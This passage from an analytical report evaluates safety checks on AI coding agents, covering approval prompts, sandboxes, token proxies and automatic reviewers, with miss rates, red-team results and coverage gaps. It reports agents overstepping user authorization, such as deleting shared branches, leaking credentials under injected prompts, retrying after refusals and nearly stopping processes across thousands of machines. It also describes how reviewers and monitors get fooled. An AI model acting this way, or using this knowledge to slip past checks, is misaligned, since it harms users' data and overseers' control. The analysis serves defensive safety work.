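Reddy and colleagues come closest to testing whether a check's location matters. In their second set of tasks, set in a retail shop, the tools already enforced their own rules, and adding gates made little difference. This suggests that a harness check adds little if it repeats one the service already makes. But the shop's tasks and rules differed from the airline's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of location. It also does not show whether harness checks help when they use information the service lacks, such as the user's request.

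### The missing experiment

A direct test would run agents with the same model, tasks and written instructions under four conditions: no check, a check in the harness, the same check in the service, and both. Some tasks should be likely to cause ordinary mistakes, some should contain injected instructions, and enough should require legitimate deletions to show when a check blocks useful work. The researchers would have to run live agents in each condition instead of replaying recorded calls, because agents may try another route after a refusal.

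The experiment would need more than one rule, because the harness and the service have different information. Either could enforce "Delete only temporary databases" if both can identify which databases are temporary. Enforcing "Delete only the database the user named" requires the user's request, which the service normally does not receive. A third rule could protect a database that another program has just started using, since the service would have that information before the harness did. Some agents should also have a shell, so that the experiment includes calls that bypass the harness's check.

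Comparing the four conditions would also show whether the two checks fail independently. In the earlier worked example, where they did, the loss per 100 unwanted deletions fell from 5 databases with the service's safeguard alone to 1.4 with both checks. Repeating the comparison for each rule would show which rules are worth checking twice.

The experiment would have to be larger than most of those above. Researchers would need roughly 370 unwanted deletion attempts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between losses of 5% and 1.4% at the usual 5% significance level. *Agenra*'s comparison of fixed attacks had 20. The experiment is still feasible because benchmarks such as AgentDojo already simulate the tools and the data behind them, so researchers can change the code on both sides.

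## Records of approval prompts, sandboxes and automatic reviewers in use

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence on how well harness checks work in daily use comes from the companies that make coding agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor have published figures on how often users approve proposed actions, how much a sandbox reduces the number of approval prompts, and how many harmful actions an automatic reviewer misses. Most of these figures describe the companies' own products, but outside researchers have tested some of the same mechanisms.

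### Asking a person before a call

When the model proposes a command, the harness checks it against the user's rules. It runs commands the user has allowed in advance, refuses forbidden ones, and waits for the user to approve or decline the rest. If the user declines a command, the harness reports the refusal to the model, which can try something else. In October 2025, Claude Code requested approval before changing files and before running most commands, with exceptions for harmless ones such as `echo`, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025).

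Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% in August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic does not give the number of prompts behind either figure. A high rate doesn't prove that people approve by habit, because a careful reader would also approve 97 of 100 commands if 97 were fine. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

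A test with a known right answer gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, which replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had no data to lose, so people working on their own projects might be more careful.

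People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, and participants who had to approve every action let through about 40% of these. Overreach was common in this test, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Yan's participants also judged everyday actions, such as spending money or sending a message, which are easier to understand than shell commands.

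Another group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. These rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but about 60% of the overreaching actions went through. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when prompted, and they usually approved.

Developers' own accounts fall between these results. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so practitioners are probably less careful than they reported. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher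 privileges, which suggests that a harness should reserve its prompts for such actions.

### Confining files and network access

A sandbox lets most commands run without an approval prompt by limiting what they can affect. In Claude Code's sandbox, the operating system applies the limits to each command and every program it starts. They can change files only in the project folder, and can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the destination against a list of approved domains and prompts the user about new ones.

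This works even if the harness doesn't understand the command. A person or a word filter may miss a deletion hidden in a long shell command, but the operating system will still refuse it if the file is outside the project folder. Anthropic stresses that a sandbox must limit both file and network access, because an agent with only the file limit could still send out secrets it had read, and one with only the network limit could change system files and use them to escape the sandbox.

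Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. In February 2026, Cursor reported that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that about a third of requests on supported systems run in the sandbox (Haugland, 2026, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*). Neither company states a sample size, and they count different things, so the figures do not show whose sandbox is better. The figures also measure only convenience, and neither company reports whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully or lost less data.

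Cursor's sandbox for Apple computers also blocks changes to most of the harness's own settings files and to scripts that Git runs automatically, which addresses the earlier problem of agents that can rewrite the checks meant to restrain them. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company preferred a sandbox to very detailed lists of permitted commands. The code editor Zed also sandboxes its agent's terminal by default and forbids changes to the folder where Git keeps a project's history.

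Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* advises finding out where a link leads before checking the path, to guard against links like the junctions in the deletion of 48,218 files. It also describes Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files). Users can make a folder read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last setting would stop an agent from deleting lecture notes while updating their page numbers, but the agent could still overwrite them with worse versions.

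A coding agent must be able to change its project, so its sandbox usually doesn't protect the project's files from it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent can still modify code in a writable project folder, and that any network access can still leak data the agent can read. Agents also sometimes act through routes that the harness doesn't check.

### Keeping tokens out of the model's reach

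An agent often needs to use a service for which it should not hold the token. Claude Code on the web, which runs in Anthropic's data centres, handles this with a proxy between the sandbox and GitHub, a service that stores code. Suppose the agent wants to upload a change:

1. Git, running inside the sandbox, sends the change to the proxy with a limited credential made for this purpose.
2. The proxy verifies the credential and checks the request, for example that the change goes to the branch (a separate line of work) that the user chose.
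3. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real token and forwards it to GitHub.
4. GitHub authenticates and authorizes the request as usual.

The proxy is an example of the relay described earlier, which keeps the token outside the sandbox. Other companies build the same mechanism for any service. Cloudflare, for example, lets programmers write a little code that adds the right token to requests for a particular address. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's own password store and gives the virtual machine a narrower token for one session. Revoking that token doesn't affect the user's credentials.

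A proxy that keeps the token from the agent does not depend on the model's judgement, so it has no error rate in the usual sense. But it protects the data less well than the token, because the agent can still delete a database without seeing the token if the proxy forwards every well-formed request. The proxy therefore needs rules about what to forward, and its author has to anticipate the harmful requests.

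Claude Code's local sandbox lets the agent read files by default, so it might find an old token in an ordinary file, like the one at PocketOS. The agent could not use the token from inside the sandbox unless the service's domain was on the approved list. An owner can keep the agent from finding such tokens by blocking the folders that contain credentials.

### Comparing the action with the task

Some actions have to leave the sandbox, and asking a person about each one brings the fatigue back. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore offer a second model that reviews actions in the person's place. In Claude Code, this is called auto mode. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, it works like this:

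1. The harness lets some actions through without review, including reading files, searching, and editing files inside the project folder, where version control can reveal and reverse changes.
2. For everything else, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the agent's explanations or the results of the tools.
3. A fast first check answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
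4. If it flags the action, the reviewer considers it again with written reasoning. It looks for a rule against the action, then for an exception, and then for evidence that the user authorized it.
5. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the harness turns to the user.

The reviewer doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which could contain text injected through a web page. In one example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent prepared to delete branches from the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, so the reviewer should block the deletion.

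OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the automatic reviewer in its coding agent Codex considers only requests to go beyond the sandbox, and that turning the reviewer on gives the agent no new permissions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times, compared with the 720 times it would have asked without the reviewer.

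| Reviewer and date | Sample of harmful actions | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real actions beyond what Anthropic employees had authorized | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Same test as above |
| Codex, April 2026 | Artificial cases of unauthorized transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved |
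| Claude Code, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands from the test with paid testers | 11% | No figure given |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real mistakes by an agent trying to help. But the sample has only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out harm that nobody noticed.

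In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried different instructions to correct such errors but found none that helped more than they hurt.

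### One thousand proposed actions

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. If the reviewer misses a share *m* of the harmful actions and blocks a share *f* of the harmless ones, then

harmful actions that pass = 10 × *m*

harmless actions blocked = 990 × *f*

With Anthropic's March figures, *m* is 0.17 and *f* is 0.004. On average, the reviewer lets 1.7 harmful actions through and blocks the other 8.3, along with about 4 harmless ones. After a refusal, the agent often finds another way without asking the user. In OpenAI's example, three of seven refusals led to a question. At that rate, 12 refusals would interrupt the user about five times, compared with up to 1,000 times if the harness asked about every action.

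| Who reviews the 1,000 actions | Harmful actions that pass | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fast first check alone | 0.7 | 84 |
| Both checks, as in auto mode | 1.7 | 4 |
| People as inattentive as the paid testers | 8.6 | Unknown |

The first two rows show that adding the second check spares the user 80 mistaken refusals but lets through one more harmful action. The last row gives only a rough comparison because the testers faced different commands from those in Anthropic's March sample.

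As with cheat detection in games, the results also depend on how common the harm is. If only 1 of the 1,000 actions is harmful, the reviewer has about an 80% chance of catching it but also blocks about 4 harmless actions, so on average about five in six refusals are mistaken. A user who sees mostly mistaken refusals may conclude that the reviewer is useless and turn it off.

Retries can raise the risk that a harmful action gets through. Suppose an agent responds to each refusal with another harmful version of the same action. If the reviewer misses each version with a probability of 17%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three attempts passes is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. The real figure should be lower, because a reviewer that catches the first version will probably catch a similar one. The limit of three refusals in a row still makes sense, since the reviewer could miss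 any further attempt.

Inattentive human review would have added almost nothing to auto mode in the August test. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0%), and the testers caught only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so both together would have stopped 943 (89.6%). If their failures had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The remaining protection therefore has to come from a different kind of safeguard, such as a token with narrow permissions or a delayed deletion.

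### Developers who grade their own products

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the samples, labelled the actions and decided what to publish. In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the sessions, and users had chosen the mode themselves, perhaps for different kinds of work. The percentages also depend on how each mode affected which sessions were flagged.

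Outside tests of the reviewer have had mixed results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, wrote artificial attacks to find weaknesses in the reviewer. After Anthropic strengthened it, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in a test that included attacks Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 scenarios with hidden instructions ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so there were very few attacks left for the reviewer to stop.

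In the same test, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access, and 5.83% with Auto-review. This is better evidence that a reviewed mode can help when the model is easier to mislead. However, Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, paid for and published the comparison, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterward.

Independent studies produced the least favourable results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but not how much the agent could change. Yan reports that the automated review missed some actions that exceeded the user's authorization. In Yan's own study, about 46% of overreaching actions went through with automatic review, compared with about 40% when people approved each action. The reviewer was one Yan designed for everyday tasks, not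 Anthropic's, but the result shows that automatic review does not always stop more overreaching actions than a person does.

OpenAI has published the code for Auto-review, but Anthropic has not released the code for auto mode, so *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of agent defences, had to test auto mode from within Claude Code.

Both companies publish their products' limitations. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues write that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands and that it does not guarantee security. They add that it does not check what an agent does inside the sandbox.

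Developers can also report accidents that were prevented, which public incident reports lack. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand machines or containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. This shows that a harness check can prevent serious damage, but three such cases, selected by the company, are no basis for estimating how often it does.

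### When users loosen the settings

Many users find approval prompts annoying enough to avoid them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run practically any program. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of rule among a sizable minority of users at OpenAI.

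In auto mode, Claude Code ignores the broadest of these rules, which would otherwise let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer. Anthropic also made auto mode the default, so people who never change their settings get some protection. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings file cannot turn on auto mode or the mode without prompts. This prevents code downloaded from a stranger from loosening the checks on the user's computer.

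An owner who turns off a harness check mostly endangers their own data, as does someone who disables the same-origin policy in their own browser. But in a company, one employee's settings can put everyone's data at risk. Claude Code lets administrators fix the starting mode for the whole organization. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers' habits, recommends that teams agree on permissions together.

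### What the harness covers and the service does not

The clearest gap in a service's protection is local files. Before a Git command that can discard unsaved work, auto mode shows the reviewer the current state of the project so the reviewer can check what would be lost. GitHub could not make this check because work the user has never uploaded exists only on their computer. A backup service could copy every change as it happens, but it would then hold all of the user's documents, including confidential ones. It could also only restore a deleted file, not prevent the deletion.

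**The conversation that states the task** is easier to send but harder to use. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. The computing service then receives a valid request to cancel a specific job. If the harness attached the conversation, the service could check whether the user had named that job, but it would need its own reviewer and would have to trust the harness's copy. The conversation may also contain medical details or business plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, the company that runs the model already receives the conversation, but attaching it to requests would also share it with every service the agent uses. Separate confirmation reveals less private information because the service asks only about the action itself.

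A harness can also record **the source of an instruction**, such as the user, a web page or an email. Anthropic learned how much this matters when a researcher found that a malicious file could lead Cowork to upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The upload used the attacker's valid key and went to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork has to contact to work. Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only the session's own token. Anthropic also runs the server and could have changed that instead, but requests from Cowork looked the same to the server as requests from any other client. Harnesses could send a service a signed statement of where each instruction came from. Every harness would then have to track sources in the same way, and the service's operator would need attestation or some other reason to trust the statement.

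Knowing the source of an instruction does not help if the user passes on a harmful one. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to paste a harmful prompt into Claude Code. Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt. *Ajar* points to the same weakness in auto mode's reviewer, which allowed every call the researchers tried when they put the instruction for it in the user's input. Limits on files and network destinations still work because they apply regardless of who gave the instruction.

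The last gap is in **sequences of calls across several services**. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the healthcare company Garner Health has connected Claude Code to Salesforce (sales records), Zendesk (customer enquiries) and Snowflake (data for analysis). If an agent read patient data in one of these and pasted it into a reply in another, each service would receive a permitted request from an authorized employee. To recognise the leak, the services would have to share their logs and agree on how to match entries, which would reveal to each what the company does with the others. The company could collect the logs itself without sharing them, but it would usually discover the leak only after the reply had gone out.

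The harness can check the reply before sending it, but auto mode's reviewer receives only the agent's database query, not the result, because Anthropic withholds tool results to protect the reviewer from injected text. The harness can at least log the whole sequence for people to examine later. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.
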